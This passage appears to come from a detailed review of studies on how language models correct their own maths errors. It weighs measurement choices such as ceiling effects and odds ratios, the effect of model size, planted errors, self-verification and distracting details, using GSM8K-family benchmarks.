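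GPT-4o has the highest share of errors removed and the highest odds ratio, but it had very few errors to remove. Only eight of its 500 answers were still wrong after full MAPS, and four more would have lowered its odds ratio from 5.7 to 3.8. Its CoT score of 91.5% is also uncertain, since no whole number of correct answers out of 500 gives that percentage. The figure of 118% for the gap closed is even less certain, because the gap was only 2.8 points with CoT. The figure would be 82% if GPT-4o had finished half a point below its GSM8K score instead of half a point above.

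### Why the measures disagree

GPT-4o could gain at most 8.5 points on P2, while Llama 3.1-8B could gain at most 62.4. Because of this ceiling effect, measuring gains in points favours the weaker model almost regardless of how well reflection works.

Psychologists have run into the same problem. When people watch a rapid stream of items, they often miss a second target that comes soon after the first, and some experiments suggested that a harder first target made these misses more common. *T1 difficulty does not modulate the magnitude of the attentional blink* reviewed the evidence and found that scores for the different difficulty levels converged near 100% in every experiment that had found the effect and in none of the others. The ceiling therefore probably created the apparent effect.

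The share of errors removed corrects for the ceiling, but it may overcorrect. Suppose that reflection multiplies every model's odds of a right answer by the same factor $\theta$. A model with starting accuracy $p$ then removes this share of its errors:

$$\frac{(\theta - 1)\,p}{1 + (\theta - 1)\,p}$$

The share of errors removed rises with $p$, so a better model removes a larger share even though $\theta$ is the same for every model. With $\theta = 3.5$, the formula gives 48% for Llama 3.1-8B and 66% for Llama 3.1-70B, very close to the 49% and 65% in the results. The corresponding gains are 30.2 and 13.8 points. A single odds ratio therefore reproduces both results: the smaller model gains more points, and the larger model removes a larger share of its errors.

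We can conclude that reflection helped both models equally, and that the odds ratio is the right measure, only if equal changes in the odds reflect equal changes in ability. *Discourse on measurement* uses memory tests to illustrate the problem. Two treatments can affect the strength of a memory independently and still appear to interact in the percentage of words that people recall, because recall doesn't rise in proportion to strength. We can observe recall but not strength, just as we can observe a model's accuracy but not whatever ability lies behind it.

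*Modeling the link between the plausibility of statements and the truth effect* similarly notes that an interaction between two factors can appear or disappear when percentages are converted to logits or probits, two common transformations. The logit is the logarithm of the odds. The probit is the percentage's position on a bell curve, in standard deviations.

The choice between these two transformations changes the result for Gemma-2. The 27B model gained more on the logit scale, but the 9B model gained slightly more on the probit scale (0.77 standard deviations against 0.74). For Llama, the 8B model gained more on both scales, barely on the logit and more clearly on the probit (0.78 against 0.65). I see no strong reason to prefer either scale for language models.

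The best measure therefore depends on the question. The gain in points shows how many more problems a model will solve. The share of errors removed shows how well a model repairs its own mistakes when it knows about them. The share of the gap closed reflects robustness, but it also depends on how reflection affects GSM8K scores, and it becomes erratic when the original gap is small. None of these is a pure measure of how much a model benefits from reflection.

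### The larger models' lead mostly disappears on easier tests

If larger models were generally better at repairing their mistakes, they should also remove a larger share of their errors on the other tests. For the two families, these are the shares that full MAPS removed:

| Model | GSM8K (%) | Main (%) | P1 (%) | P2 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-8B | 75 | 64 | 56 | 49 |
| Llama 3.1-70B | 69 | 64 | 66 | 65 |
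| Gemma-2-9b | 63 | 64 | 64 | 57 |
| Gemma-2-27b | 72 | 61 | 56 | 70 |

The larger models show no consistent advantage. P2 is the only test on which both of them lead. On the main version, the Llama models are level and the smaller Gemma is slightly ahead. On P1, the larger Llama leads by 10 points, but the smaller Gemma leads by 8. The shares are imprecise on some of these tests because the larger models made so few errors (Gemma-2-27b had only about 25 wrong answers on GSM8K).

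The share for Llama 3.1-8B falls with each increase in difficulty, while the share for Llama 3.1-70B stays between 64% and 69%. Perhaps the smaller model can't solve more of the harder problems at all, so another attempt doesn't help. That would be a real effect of size, and it would matter for altered problems with added steps.

However, most of the decline also follows from the formula above. With an odds ratio of 3.5 on all four tests, Llama 3.1-8B's starting scores would give shares of 67%, 66%, 61% and 48%. The observed decline is steeper, but not by enough to rule out a single odds ratio.

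### How strong is the evidence?

If the 500 questions behind each P2 score were independent, the difference in errors removed would be about 3.1 standard errors between the two Llama models and 2.5 between the two Gemma models. Both differences would be statistically significant, since the usual threshold is about 2 standard errors.

But many of the questions share a template, so treating them as separate can understate the standard error. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives examples from other tests. On MGSM, which presents each school mathematics problem in several languages, grouping the versions of a problem made the standard error 1.9 times as large as treating them as separate questions. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, grouping made it three times as large.

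If the increase on P2 were the same as on MGSM, the two differences in errors removed would shrink to 1.6 and 1.3 standard errors. Neither would be significant alone, but together they would be borderline. The true correction could be somewhat smaller, because MGSM has ten versions of each problem, while the P2 samples average at least five questions per template. The small models' lead in points is more secure and would still be about 3.5 standard errors for Llama and 2.6 for Gemma.

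It is also uncertain whether the odds ratios are nearly equal. Even assuming the questions are independent, the Llama 8B model's odds ratio could plausibly be anywhere from about 26% lower to 46% higher than the 70B model's. The experiment therefore couldn't detect a moderate effect of model size, so "no clear trend" doesn't show that size makes no difference.

Two pairs are also very little evidence for how the gain changes with size. The larger Llama has nearly nine times as many parameters as the smaller one, and the larger Gemma has three times as many. Comparisons across families add little, because the models also differ in their training data and methods. Mistral-Small-24b did better than Llama 3.1-70B on all four measures, so these differences can outweigh size. GPT-4o is presumably larger than GPT-4o-mini, but their sizes aren't published, so that pair can't show how the gain changes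 with scale.

The models also missed different problems, which makes their gains harder to compare. Llama 3.1-8B got 312 of 500 wrong with CoT, and Llama 3.1-70B got 104 wrong. The small model's errors probably include many fairly easy problems that the large one solved on its first attempt. A better comparison would take only the problems that both models missed and count how many each repaired. This would need the individual answers and work only if both models had received the same questions. Miller recommends comparing models question by question anyway, since this usually gives a smaller standard error than comparing two averages.

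For inference, a rerun could extend the regression that Długosz and colleagues used for altered problems:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 R + \beta_2 L + \beta_3 RL + u_t$$

Here $R$ is 1 after reflection and 0 before, $L$ is 1 for the larger model and 0 for the smaller, and $u_t$ is again a separate baseline for each template. The coefficient $\beta_3$ is the larger model's gain in log odds minus the smaller model's. Calculated from the published Llama scores, it is about −0.04. Resampling whole templates would give its uncertainty and account for the same question appearing before and after reflection, but it would not show whether log odds are the right scale.

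### The answer key favours strong models

All of these gains also depend on the answer key, which protects more right answers in a larger model. In the first round of MAPS on P2, Llama 3.1-8B gained 16.4 points from a starting score of 37.6%. Without the key, it could change up to 44% of its right answers to wrong ones in that round without falling below its starting score, assuming it still corrected as many wrong answers. Llama 3.1-70B gained 8.4 points from a starting score of 79.2%, so its limit would be only 11% under the same assumption.

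Larger models may well be better at leaving correct answers unchanged, but MAPS never tested this. In some experiments without an answer key, weaker models corrected a larger share of their errors than stronger ones did, a pattern known as the accuracy-correction paradox. This is some evidence against a general advantage for strong models.

### Do small models write worse reflection prompts?

The most direct sign of a size effect in the MAPS results is that, after one round, Llama 3.1-8B scored lower on P2 with its own prompts (54.0%) than with the fixed prompt (60.0%). It corrected about 82 of its 312 errors with its own prompts and 112 with the fixed prompt. The other seven models all scored at least slightly higher with their own prompts.

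De Souza Loureiro and colleagues suspect that small models struggle with such prompts. A plausible reason is that the model has to invent an example problem for each prompt. A model that solves only 38% of P2 problems will probably get many of its own examples wrong, and may then learn from a faulty solution.

But the other results for small models don't fit this explanation very well:

| Test | Llama 3.1-8B, fixed (%) | Llama 3.1-8B, own (%) | Gemma-2-9b, fixed (%) | Gemma-2-9b, own (%) |
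|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 92.0 | 91.0 | 88.8 | 91.4 |
| Main | 89.0 | 85.2 | 85.0 | 88.2 |
| P1 | 74.0 | 75.4 | 79.4 | 83.8 |
| P2 | 60.0 | 54.0 | 63.2 | 68.4 |
| MATH 500 | 41 | 47 | 43 | 50 |

Gemma-2-9b did better with its own prompts on all five tests, and its advantage on the GSM tests grew as the problems became harder. Llama 3.1-8B did better with its own prompts on P1 and on MATH 500, where inventing a correct example should be at least as difficult. If small models generally wrote poor reflection prompts, we would expect the opposite. The paper contrasts Llama 3.1-8B with Mistral-Small-24b, which it describes as benefiting consistently, but doesn't discuss Gemma-2-9b's larger gains.

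Llama's 6-point loss on P2 would be statistically significant if the questions were independent, but it probably isn't after allowing for the templates they share. It is also the worst result among eight models, and the worst of eight can look bad by chance. I would treat it as a reason to test whether small models can write useful prompts, not as evidence that they can't.

A simple test would be to have Llama 3.1-8B follow the reflection prompts that Llama 3.1-70B wrote for the same problems, and vice versa. If the 8B model improved with the larger model's prompts, its weakness would be in writing them. Otherwise, it would more likely have trouble following such prompts or solving the problems at all. De Souza Loureiro and colleagues have released their code and prompt templates, so this test would take little extra work, and checking the invented examples for wrong solutions would take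 even less.

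## Other experiments on model size and self-correction

Larger models are better at catching any given error, but their own errors seem to be harder to catch. Most of the other experiments on size and self-correction fit this pattern, even though their main results seem to conflict. In one, the most accurate model corrected the smallest share of its own errors. In another, the largest model gained the most from refinement. In a third, small models rarely recovered from errors that researchers had inserted into their working.

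### The accuracy-correction paradox

Li (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, gave three models 500 of the harder GSM8K problems. Each problem met at least two of three conditions: a question of more than 100 characters, at least four calculations in the solution, and at least three different operations. Li then kept only the wrong answers. Each model had to judge whether its solution was correct and revise it once. In a separate test, it had to reflect and solve the problem again for up to three rounds.

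| Model | Accuracy (%) | Wrong answers | Recognized as wrong (%) | Corrected in one pass (%) | Corrected in up to three rounds (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Chat | 94.0 | 30 | 56.7 | 16.7 | 20.0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 66.4 | 168 | 81.5 | 26.8 | 67.9 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 70.4 | 148 | 10.1 | 29.1 | 60.8 |

Li calls this the *accuracy-correction paradox*, because the most accurate model corrected the smallest share of its errors. The paper bases the claim on the single pass, where the evidence is weak. DeepSeek corrected five of its 30 errors, and at the other models' average rate it would have corrected about eight. The evidence from three rounds is much stronger. DeepSeek corrected six errors, compared with about 19 at the other models' rate, and a difference that large is very unlikely to be due to chance.

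Li's explanation is the *error depth hypothesis*, that stronger models make fewer errors but the errors they do make are deeper and harder to repair. Calculation errors made up 62% of GPT-3.5's mistakes, 37% of Claude's and 22% of DeepSeek's. Misreadings of the problem made up 38% of Claude's mistakes and 44% of DeepSeek's, and errors of logic made up 25% and 33%. If the hypothesis is right, reflection will help less and less with altered problems as models improve, because calculation errors will disappear first and misreadings will remain.

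The evidence for the hypothesis is weak, though. Each model labelled its own errors, and a model that has misread a problem may well label the error as another type. DeepSeek's percentages can't come from all 30 of its errors, since no whole number out of 30 gives 44%. They fit four, three and two errors out of nine, and the other two models' percentages fit eight errors each. Elsewhere the paper gives GPT-3.5 and Claude accuracies of 68% and 73.3%, which would mean eight errors in 25 problems and eight in 30. So the error types may come from a small pilot run.

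Claude's results don't fit the hypothesis very well either. If reflection repaired every calculation error and nothing else, it would correct 22% of DeepSeek's errors, 62% of GPT-3.5's and 37% of Claude's. The first two figures are close to the three-round results, but Claude corrected 61%, so it must have repaired many of the errors classed as deep under the hypothesis.

Faulty questions could explain part of DeepSeek's low rate. If 2% of GSM8K problems are broken, as Cobbe and colleagues thought possible, about ten of the 500 have no sensible answer. Those ten would make up a third of DeepSeek's errors but only about 6% of GPT-3.5's. Leaving out ten problems raises DeepSeek's three-round rate to 30%, which is still less than half the rate of the other two. In the MAPS results on GSM8K, the two models with the highest initial accuracy also removed the smallest shares of their errors (33%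 and 39%).

Testing only wrong answers also makes the detection rates hard to interpret. A model that rejected every solution would score 100%, so GPT-3.5's 81.5% may partly reflect a tendency to reject solutions, and Claude's 10.1% a tendency to accept them. Detection can't have mattered much in the three-round test, because Claude recognized only 15 of its errors but corrected 90. Li suggests that solving the problem repeatedly makes up for weak detection. If so, the test partly measures the benefit of extra attempts.

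In ordinary use, the models would revise their right answers too. DeepSeek had 470 right answers, and changing seven of them to wrong ones would have outweighed its six corrections. GPT-3.5 had 332 and could have changed up to 114 of them to wrong ones without a net loss of accuracy. The results also aren't strictly about size, because the three models come from three companies and Li compares them by accuracy rather than by size.

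### Refinement with 1.7B, 7B and 14B models

In *From Harm to Help*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025) measured the net effect of refinement, including any correct answers that it made wrong. Their method first shows the model a solved problem similar to the new one. The model compares the two, works out which parts of the strategy carry over and writes its reasoning for the new problem. In each refinement round, it suggests changes to that reasoning, reviews the suggestions and applies the best one, all without an answer key.

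All three models are reasoning models. The smallest is Qwen3-1.7B, and the other two are Qwen models that DeepSeek trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1. Each score is an average over five runs.

| Test | Model | Before refinement (%) | Round 1 (%) | Round 2 (%) | Round 3 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 1.7B | 41.3 | 42.7 | 40.7 | 42.0 |
| AIME 2025 | 7B | 48.0 | 50.0 | 51.3 | 51.3 |
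| AIME 2025 | 14B | 54.0 | 59.3 | 59.3 | 60.0 |
| GPQA | 1.7B | 40.3 | 41.2 | 41.6 | 42.4 |
| GPQA | 7B | 53.3 | 55.2 | 54.7 | 54.1 |
| GPQA | 14B | 59.6 | 60.4 | 61.2 | 63.0 |

On AIME, the 14B model gained 6 points, almost all of them in the first round. The smallest model, at 1.7B, peaked after one round, fell below its starting score after the second and finished slightly above it. Wang and colleagues describe this as regression, but over five runs of 30 problems, its scores correspond to 62, 64, 61 and 63 right answers out of 150. These differences look more like noise around a constant score. On GPQA, the 1.7B model improved in every round, while the 7B model peaked after the first.

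The 14B model's lead is more convincing because it appears on both tests and can't be explained by a ceiling effect, since the model had the least room to improve and still gained the most points. It also removed the largest share of its errors on AIME, 13% compared with 6% for the 7B model and 1% for the 1.7B model. Even so, 6 points on AIME is about two problems per run.

Plain Self-Refine, which Wang and colleagues ran for comparison, gave less consistent results. Compared with answering directly, it changed AIME accuracy by −1.3, +3.3 and +6.7 points, from the smallest model to the largest. On GPQA the changes were +1.6, +2.9 and +1.2 points, so the 14B model gained least there. On AIME, taking the most common of three independent answers worked better than Self-Refine for the two smaller models but worse for the 14B model. A vote among 32 answers, which Wang and colleagues consider to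 use roughly as much compute as their full method, beat that method on AIME at all three sizes, by up to 2 points.

The experiment provides limited evidence about the effect of model size. The 1.7B model belongs to a different series with different training, so only the 7B and 14B models can be compared reasonably fairly. The paper's headline scores also use the best round for each model and test, which a user couldn't identify without the answers.

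### Errors planted in a model's working

When models revise their own answers, each one faces a different set of errors. Researchers can control this by planting the errors themselves. Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, did so in four steps:

1. The model writes the first 100 tokens (roughly 75 words) of its solution.
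2. Another model, Llama 3.1-405B, puts a mistake into this opening, for example by moving a decimal point or replacing multiplication with division.
3. The first model continues from the altered opening as if it had written all of it.
4. Llama 3.1-405B marks the final answer using the reference solution.

The model receives no instruction to check anything. In one problem, Eliza works 45 hours, earning $10 an hour for the first 40 and 1.2 times that for overtime. The planted mistake put the overtime rate at 1.5 times. Llama 3.3-70B first calculated $15 an hour, then noted that the problem gives 1.2 and corrected the figure to $12.

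In a second version of the test, a separate model wrote the openings, so every model continued from the same mistakes. The table shows accuracy with and without a planted error. The "share lost" columns refer to the models' own openings.

| Model | GSM8K, no error (%) | Own opening (%) | Shared opening (%) | Share lost (%) | MATH-500, no error (%) | Own opening (%) | Share lost (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
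| Command R7B | 88.0 | 10.8 | 8.8 | 88 | 59.0 | 18.0 | 69 |
| Nemo 12B | 87.7 | 9.3 | 9.2 | 89 | 45.4 | 14.4 | 68 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 90.8 | 12.1 | 16.3 | 87 | 57.8 | 25.4 | 56 |
| QwQ 32B Preview | 95.2 | 66.4 | 24.0 | 30 | 85.5 | 61.6 | 28 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 96.4 | 43.1 | 46.4 | 55 | 75.0 | 52.2 | 30 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 95.1 | 41.8 | 39.0 | 56 | 85.1 | 54.0 | 37 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (671B) | 96.4 | 89.3 | 87.0 | 7 | 91.9 | 90.0 | 2 |

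Leaving out DeepSeek-R1, the average loss was 61.6 points. That figure applies to GSM8K with the models' own openings, and the same calculation for MATH-500 gives 30.4 points. On GSM8K, the three models below 30 billion parameters lost 78.1 points on average and nearly nine-tenths of their accuracy. The three larger ones lost 45.1 points. (The paper gives 41.7, which doesn't match its own scores.)

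The experiment also included GSM-Symbolic and the GSM8K problems behind it, apparently with 100 questions each. Without planted errors, the six models other than R1 averaged 91.3% on the altered problems and 93.0% on the originals. With errors planted at the start of their own answers, they averaged 31.0% on the altered problems and 28.7% on the originals. So the models recovered at least as often on the altered problems. This is some evidence that new names and numbers don't make a slip harder to notice, though it doesn't show whether they make a misreading harder to notice.

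Silver and colleagues found that larger models recovered from errors more often, but they tested only one or two models from any developer's series and say that firmer conclusions would need a controlled comparison within families. Training also matters. QwQ, a reasoning model, solved 66.4% of GSM8K problems after errors in its own openings but only 24.0% after errors in the shared ones. They suggest that QwQ's checking depends on a familiar writing style.

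*Fragile Thoughts* (Aravindan and Kejriwal, 2026) later tested more models and also found a large effect of scale. It gave 13 models partly finished GSM8K solutions containing various kinds of changes, with 100 problems for each kind. Wrong calculations, such as 9 × 4 = 15, reduced the small models' accuracy by 50% to 60% and the large models' accuracy by far less. Size helped less when the solution switched units, for instance from minutes to seconds. The arithmetic was still correct, but the model had to convert the result back, and even mid-sized models' accuracy fell by more than 5%. Some of the model sizes are third-party estimates because the companies don't publish them.

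### Planted errors are not like natural ones

A model may continue from a mistake because it can't recognize it or because nothing prompts it to look. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, separated these causes by placing the same error either in the model's own answer or in the user's message. The *blind spot* compares how often the model reached the right answer in the two cases:

$$\text{blind spot} = 1 - \frac{P(\text{correct} \mid \text{error in own answer})}{P(\text{correct} \mid \text{error in user's message})}$$

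Across 14 open models without reasoning training, the average blind spot was 64.5%. At that average, a model that recovered from 80% of errors in a user's message would recover from about 28% of the same errors in its own answer. Adding "Wait" after the mistake reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average. Much of the loss in planted-error experiments may therefore come from models that could find the mistake but don't check for it. A reflection prompt tells the model to check, so small models might do better in a reflection loop than Silver and colleagues' results suggest.

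Models catch natural errors less often than planted ones. When Tsui took errors that models had made and left uncorrected, and presented them as someone else's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8%. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, by Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025), reports a similar contrast in small models trained to spot planted mistakes. A Gemma model with 1 billion parameters recognized 83% of planted multiplication errors but only 20% of natural ones. The planted errors were fairly realistic, since samples from the program that generated them included 99% of the natural errors. How often a model recovers from planted errors is therefore a poor guide to how many of its own errors it will repair, at any size.

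### Does checking improve with pretraining?

In *Mind the Gap*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024) measured how well models from seven families check their own answers. Each model wrote 128 answers to every question and then scored them. The researchers kept the high-scoring answers and compared their accuracy with that of the full set. They call the difference the *generation-verification gap*. Its relative version divides the gain on each question by the room for improvement.

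With the more stable scoring methods, the relative gap on GSM8K and the MATH benchmark grew steadily with the amount of computation used in pretraining. The absolute gap, in points, did not show this trend. Some small models, including Qwen-1.5 0.5B and Llama-2 7B, gained nothing with nearly all scoring methods.

The growth in the relative gap is weaker evidence of better checking than it seems, because the measure is higher for models that start with higher accuracy, as was the share of errors removed in the MAPS results. If a model accepts right answers with probability $a$ and wrong ones with probability $b$, filtering multiplies the odds of a right answer by $a/b$. For the same $a/b$, the relative gap increases with starting accuracy, so it can grow with pretraining even if checking doesn't improve.

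A better test of checking ability is to hold the answers fixed and change the checker. When Song and colleagues did this with Llama-2 and Qwen-2 models, larger checkers produced larger gains on the same answers, so starting accuracy can't explain the difference. When they kept the same checker, the gains were smaller for answers written by larger models. They conclude that stronger models' errors are harder to detect. That is plausible and supports the error depth hypothesis, but they measured the gains in points, so the ceiling effect probably accounts for some of the decline.

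In four-by-four sudoku, only the largest models improved. Qwen-2 72B solved 8.8% of the puzzles, and filtering added 17 points, while the versions with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters gained practically nothing. Song and colleagues suspect that checking a finished grid, though easy in principle, requires reasoning that the smaller models lack. They also suggest that pretraining data contains plenty of checked mathematics but few checked sudokus.

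Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, found a less favourable result for self-checking in a study of 37 models and nine benchmarks, including GSM8K. They define *verifier gain* as the share of accepted answers that are right minus the model's original accuracy. Larger models judged answers more accurately overall, but more accurate models did not gain more from checking their own work and were more likely to accept their own wrong answers. Checkers from a different model family gave the largest gains, and checkers accepted more wrong answers when their own solutions were more similar to the ones they were judging.

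Lu and colleagues attribute the apparent conflict with Song and colleagues to the older models in the earlier study. Newer reasoning models may have less to gain because they already check themselves while solving. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's outputs and 73% of the DeepSeek-R1 family's, compared with 1% to 2% for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. However, the choice of measure may be enough to explain the conflict, because verifier gain is a difference in points, and Song and colleagues also found no trend in points.

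### Comparisons within one family

The Qwen3.5 experiment by Chen and colleagues is one of the few tests of revision within a single model family. On GSM8K, among cases where both the original and revised answers were readable, revision changed accuracy by +1.0, −2.3, −0.3 and +0.3 points in the models with 0.8, 2, 4 and 9 billion parameters. Across the three benchmarks used for all four models, the two smaller models changed between 4.5% and 19.9% of their readable answers, mostly for the worse, while the two larger ones changed at most 3.1%. In this family, the main benefit of size was that revision spoiled fewer right answers, and larger models were not noticeably better at correcting wrong ones.

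Chen and colleagues decline to call this a scaling law. They compared two smaller models with two larger ones, and four models can be split into two pairs in only three ways, so a test that treats each model as one observation can't give a p-value below one in three. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) draws a similarly cautious conclusion. Self-verification improved between Qwen models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, but an 8-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output was less reliable than the larger Qwen model.

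Small models can benefit from checking their own work, at least on narrow tasks. Yu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Verifying Reflection Helps Transformers with CoT Reasoning*, analysed a simplified model that checks each step and retries the ones it rejects. They proved that checking raises accuracy whenever the rate of rejecting right steps and the rate of accepting wrong ones add up to less than 1, which only requires the checker to do better than guessing. In their experiments, checking improved the performance of models with 1 to 16 million parameters in multiplication and sudoku. But these models had learned from correct labels for each step, which a general-purpose model with a reflection prompt doesn't get.

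### Weighing the explanations

Better checking is the best-supported benefit of model size. Larger models produced larger gains when they judged the same answers, and they usually recovered more often from the same planted mistakes. Li's results suggest the opposite only because each model faced its own errors. A model can be better at finding any particular mistake and still repair a smaller share of its own if it no longer makes the easy ones.

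It is less certain that those remaining errors are deeper. Gains shrink when a stronger model writes the answers, and DeepSeek did not improve after the first round in Li's experiment. Both results support the idea, but faulty questions and ceiling effects would produce some of the same pattern. A direct test would take problems that both a small and a large model got wrong, have people classify the errors, and compare how often each type is repaired.

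There is little evidence about whether larger models make better use of feedback. GPT-3.5 recognized 82% of its errors and corrected 27% in one pass, so recognizing an error is not enough to correct it. Li also had the models write their own hints about which step was wrong, then gave them those hints. DeepSeek corrected eight errors with the hints and five without, while GPT-3.5 and Claude corrected far fewer. Li states that hints hurt all three models, but the paper's figures contradict this. Three extra corrections are too few to show that DeepSeek makes better use of feedback, and it may have written better hints. To isolate the use of feedback, an experiment would have to give models of different sizes the same accurate critique of the same wrong answer.

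Some of the other disagreements arise because the studies count different things. Li reports that weaker models kept improving over three rounds, while the smallest model in Wang and colleagues' experiment hardly improved on AIME. Li counted only repairs, whereas Wang and colleagues subtracted damage from repairs, so a small model could do well on Li's measure and badly on theirs. Tsui found the blind spot at all model sizes, while planted errors did much less harm to large models. The blind spot is a ratio, so it stays the same if recovery from the model's own errors and recovery from the user's errors improve in proportion.

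The results for DeepSeek-R1 models are harder to reconcile. Lu and colleagues found that models in this family gained almost nothing from checking their own answers, but two of the family's models gained 3.3 and 6.7 points on AIME when Wang and colleagues applied Self-Refine. Lu and colleagues averaged over nine benchmarks and used the checks only to accept or reject answers. In Self-Refine, the model also writes a new solution, which may be correct even when the check is wrong. The AIME gains are also only five and ten answers out of 150, so chance could account for part of them.

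## Irrelevant details and number changes: what prompting and repeated attempts leave unsolved

One irrelevant clause can lower a language model's accuracy more than two clauses that add steps to the problem. GPT-4o solved 88.0% of the problems in P2, the version of GSM-Symbolic with two added clauses, but only 63.1% in GSM-NoOp, where the added clause doesn't affect the answer. This is a bad sign for reflection, since the model may repeat whatever misreading the extra clause caused when it rereads the problem.

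### Five small kiwis

Mirzadeh and colleagues built GSM-NoOp in 2024 by adding statements to the GSM-Symbolic templates that look relevant but don't affect the answer. In their example, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, because the size of the kiwis doesn't change the count. Both o1-mini and Llama3-8B did their arithmetic correctly but subtracted the five smaller kiwis and answered 185.

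| Model | Main (%) | P2 (%) | NoOp (%) | Main minus NoOp (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 80.7 | 37.5 | 18.0 | 62.7 |
| Gemma2-27b-it | 88.3 | 63.4 | 30.0 | 58.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 91.7 | 72.4 | 54.1 | 37.6 |
| GPT-4o | 94.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 | 31.8 |
| o1-mini | 94.5 | 89.1 | 66.0 | 28.5 |
| o1-preview | 92.7 | 94.0 | 77.4 | 15.3 |

The paper reports drops of "up to 65%", apparently in percentage points. Phi-3-mini fell from 83.7% on the full GSM8K test to 18.0%, a loss of 65.7 points or 78% of its original accuracy. The main version of GSM-Symbolic is a better baseline because it uses the same templates without the extra statement. Against that baseline, the loss is 62.7 points.

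GSM-NoOp requires no extra calculation, so greater length can't explain these drops as it might on P2. Ambiguity could explain some of them. One problem asks how much more ten loaves at $9 cost than ten muffins at $3, "if we plan to donate 3 loaves of sourdough and 2 muffins". The intended answer is $60, but o1-preview and o1-mini left out the donated items and got $39. The word "if" suggests that the donation matters, and some people would probably make the same choice. Ambiguity is a weaker excuse for another of o1-preview's mistakes. In that problem, Liam buys school supplies at today's prices, and the question mentions that prices were 10% lower last year. The model used last year's prices and got $261.90 instead of $291.

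These scores are from 2024, and current models would probably do much better, but they still aren't perfectly consistent on simple questions. In *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), the top five models got 96% to 98% right on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to answer four versions of a question correctly four times each. Most errors in that test involved images rather than irrelevant details.

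### Worked examples did not repair the mistake

Mirzadeh and colleagues tried two repairs, each with eight worked examples in the prompt.

One attempted fix gave the model eight worked examples of the same problem, with different numbers and no irrelevant statement. The model saw the right steps eight times and only had to repeat them. For most of the models shown, accuracy changed no more than it normally varies between test sets, but a few weaker models improved a lot. Mirzadeh and colleagues don't explain why, but a model that copies the steps in its examples would get the right answer here without deciding whether the extra statement matters.

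The other attempted fix gave the models eight different GSM-NoOp problems as examples, with solutions that ignored the irrelevant statements. Llama-3-8B's accuracy didn't change, and Phi-3's fell slightly.

The paper concludes that neither examples nor fine-tuning can easily solve the problem. The evidence on fine-tuning is thin because Phi-3.5 was trained on P1 problems and tested on P1 and P2, neither of which contains deliberately irrelevant statements. *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?* (2025) cites earlier work in which fine-tuning made models partly robust to irrelevant variables.

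### Why a second look may repeat the mistake

Suppose a model reviews its answer of 185. It checks that 2 × 44 = 88, that 88 − 5 = 83 and that 44 + 58 + 83 = 185, and all three calculations are correct. To find the mistake, the model has to reread the question and check whether small kiwis count, but its critique starts from the assumption that they don't.

This explanation is an inference, since Mirzadeh and colleagues didn't ask the models to review their answers. The theory of reflection in *When Does In-Context Search Help?* (2026) assumes that a model has a reasonable chance of finding its earliest wrong step after meeting the same kind of failure several times. It also warns that a model that rechecks only its newest steps can keep restarting from a faulty beginning. In the kiwi problem, a successful review would need to find the subtraction, which is the earliest wrong step but looks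 like a normal part of the working.

Experiments on other tasks also suggest that models tend to stay close to their first attempt. In *Try Again, Don't Look Back* (2026), small coding models often wrote nearly the same program again when shown their failed one. Writing a reflection first made the new program less similar, but with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, reflection still scored 6.1 points below fresh attempts. With a 7-billion-parameter model, it matched them but used 2.5 times as many output tokens. In *Illusions of reflection* (2025), models working on an open-ended task repeated their original type of failure at a rate of 85.4%, compared with 74.7% expected by chance. Their pass rates still rose by about 22 points, so reflection can be useful even when models tend to repeat mistakes.

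More thinking could also make a model abandon a correct answer. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) gave models simple counting tasks with distracting details, and most of them became less accurate as they reasoned for longer. Some considered the simple answer, then returned to the distracting details. Similarly, a model that first answered 190 might notice during a review that it hadn't used the number five, and wrongly change its answer to account for it.

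*Lost in the Noise* (2026) sampled five answers to each question and found that the longer ones were less accurate on every benchmark and model it tested with distracting text. But a model may write more when it is confused, so this comparison can't show that the extra reasoning caused the errors.

### Checking every step on GSM-PLUS

Li and colleagues tested a method that checks the solution while the model is still writing it. Their *compositional prompting* works as follows:

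1. The model lists the key facts in the problem.
2. It sets a goal for the next step.
3. It reviews a draft calculation for that goal, and rewrites the calculation if it strongly believes there is an error.
4. It checks whether the result answers the question. If not, it returns to step 2.

The model gets no answer key. The prompt tells it to watch for irrelevant details and to answer "None" if the problem has no valid answer. Li and colleagues tested the method with GPT-3.5-Turbo on 120 GSM8K problems and eight altered versions of each. They also tested chain-of-thought (CoT) prompting with voting, which takes the most common of five answers, and compositional prompting with voting, which combines samples that agree on the goal and result of each step.

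| Alteration | CoT (%) | Compositional (%) | CoT, voting (%) | Compositional, voting (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original problems) | 74.2 | 76.7 | 76.7 | 80.0 |
| New numbers | 70.0 | 75.0 | 80.0 | 75.8 |
| More digits | 75.8 | 75.0 | 80.0 | 82.5 |
| Decimals and fractions | 66.7 | 62.5 | 67.5 | 71.7 |
| Added operation | 50.8 | 52.5 | 59.2 | 60.8 |
| Reversed question | 63.3 | 64.2 | 65.8 | 71.7 |
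| New wording | 72.5 | 78.3 | 80.8 | 78.3 |
| Irrelevant details | 63.3 | 62.5 | 61.7 | 70.8 |
| Missing information | 40.8 | 54.2 | 40.0 | 55.8 |
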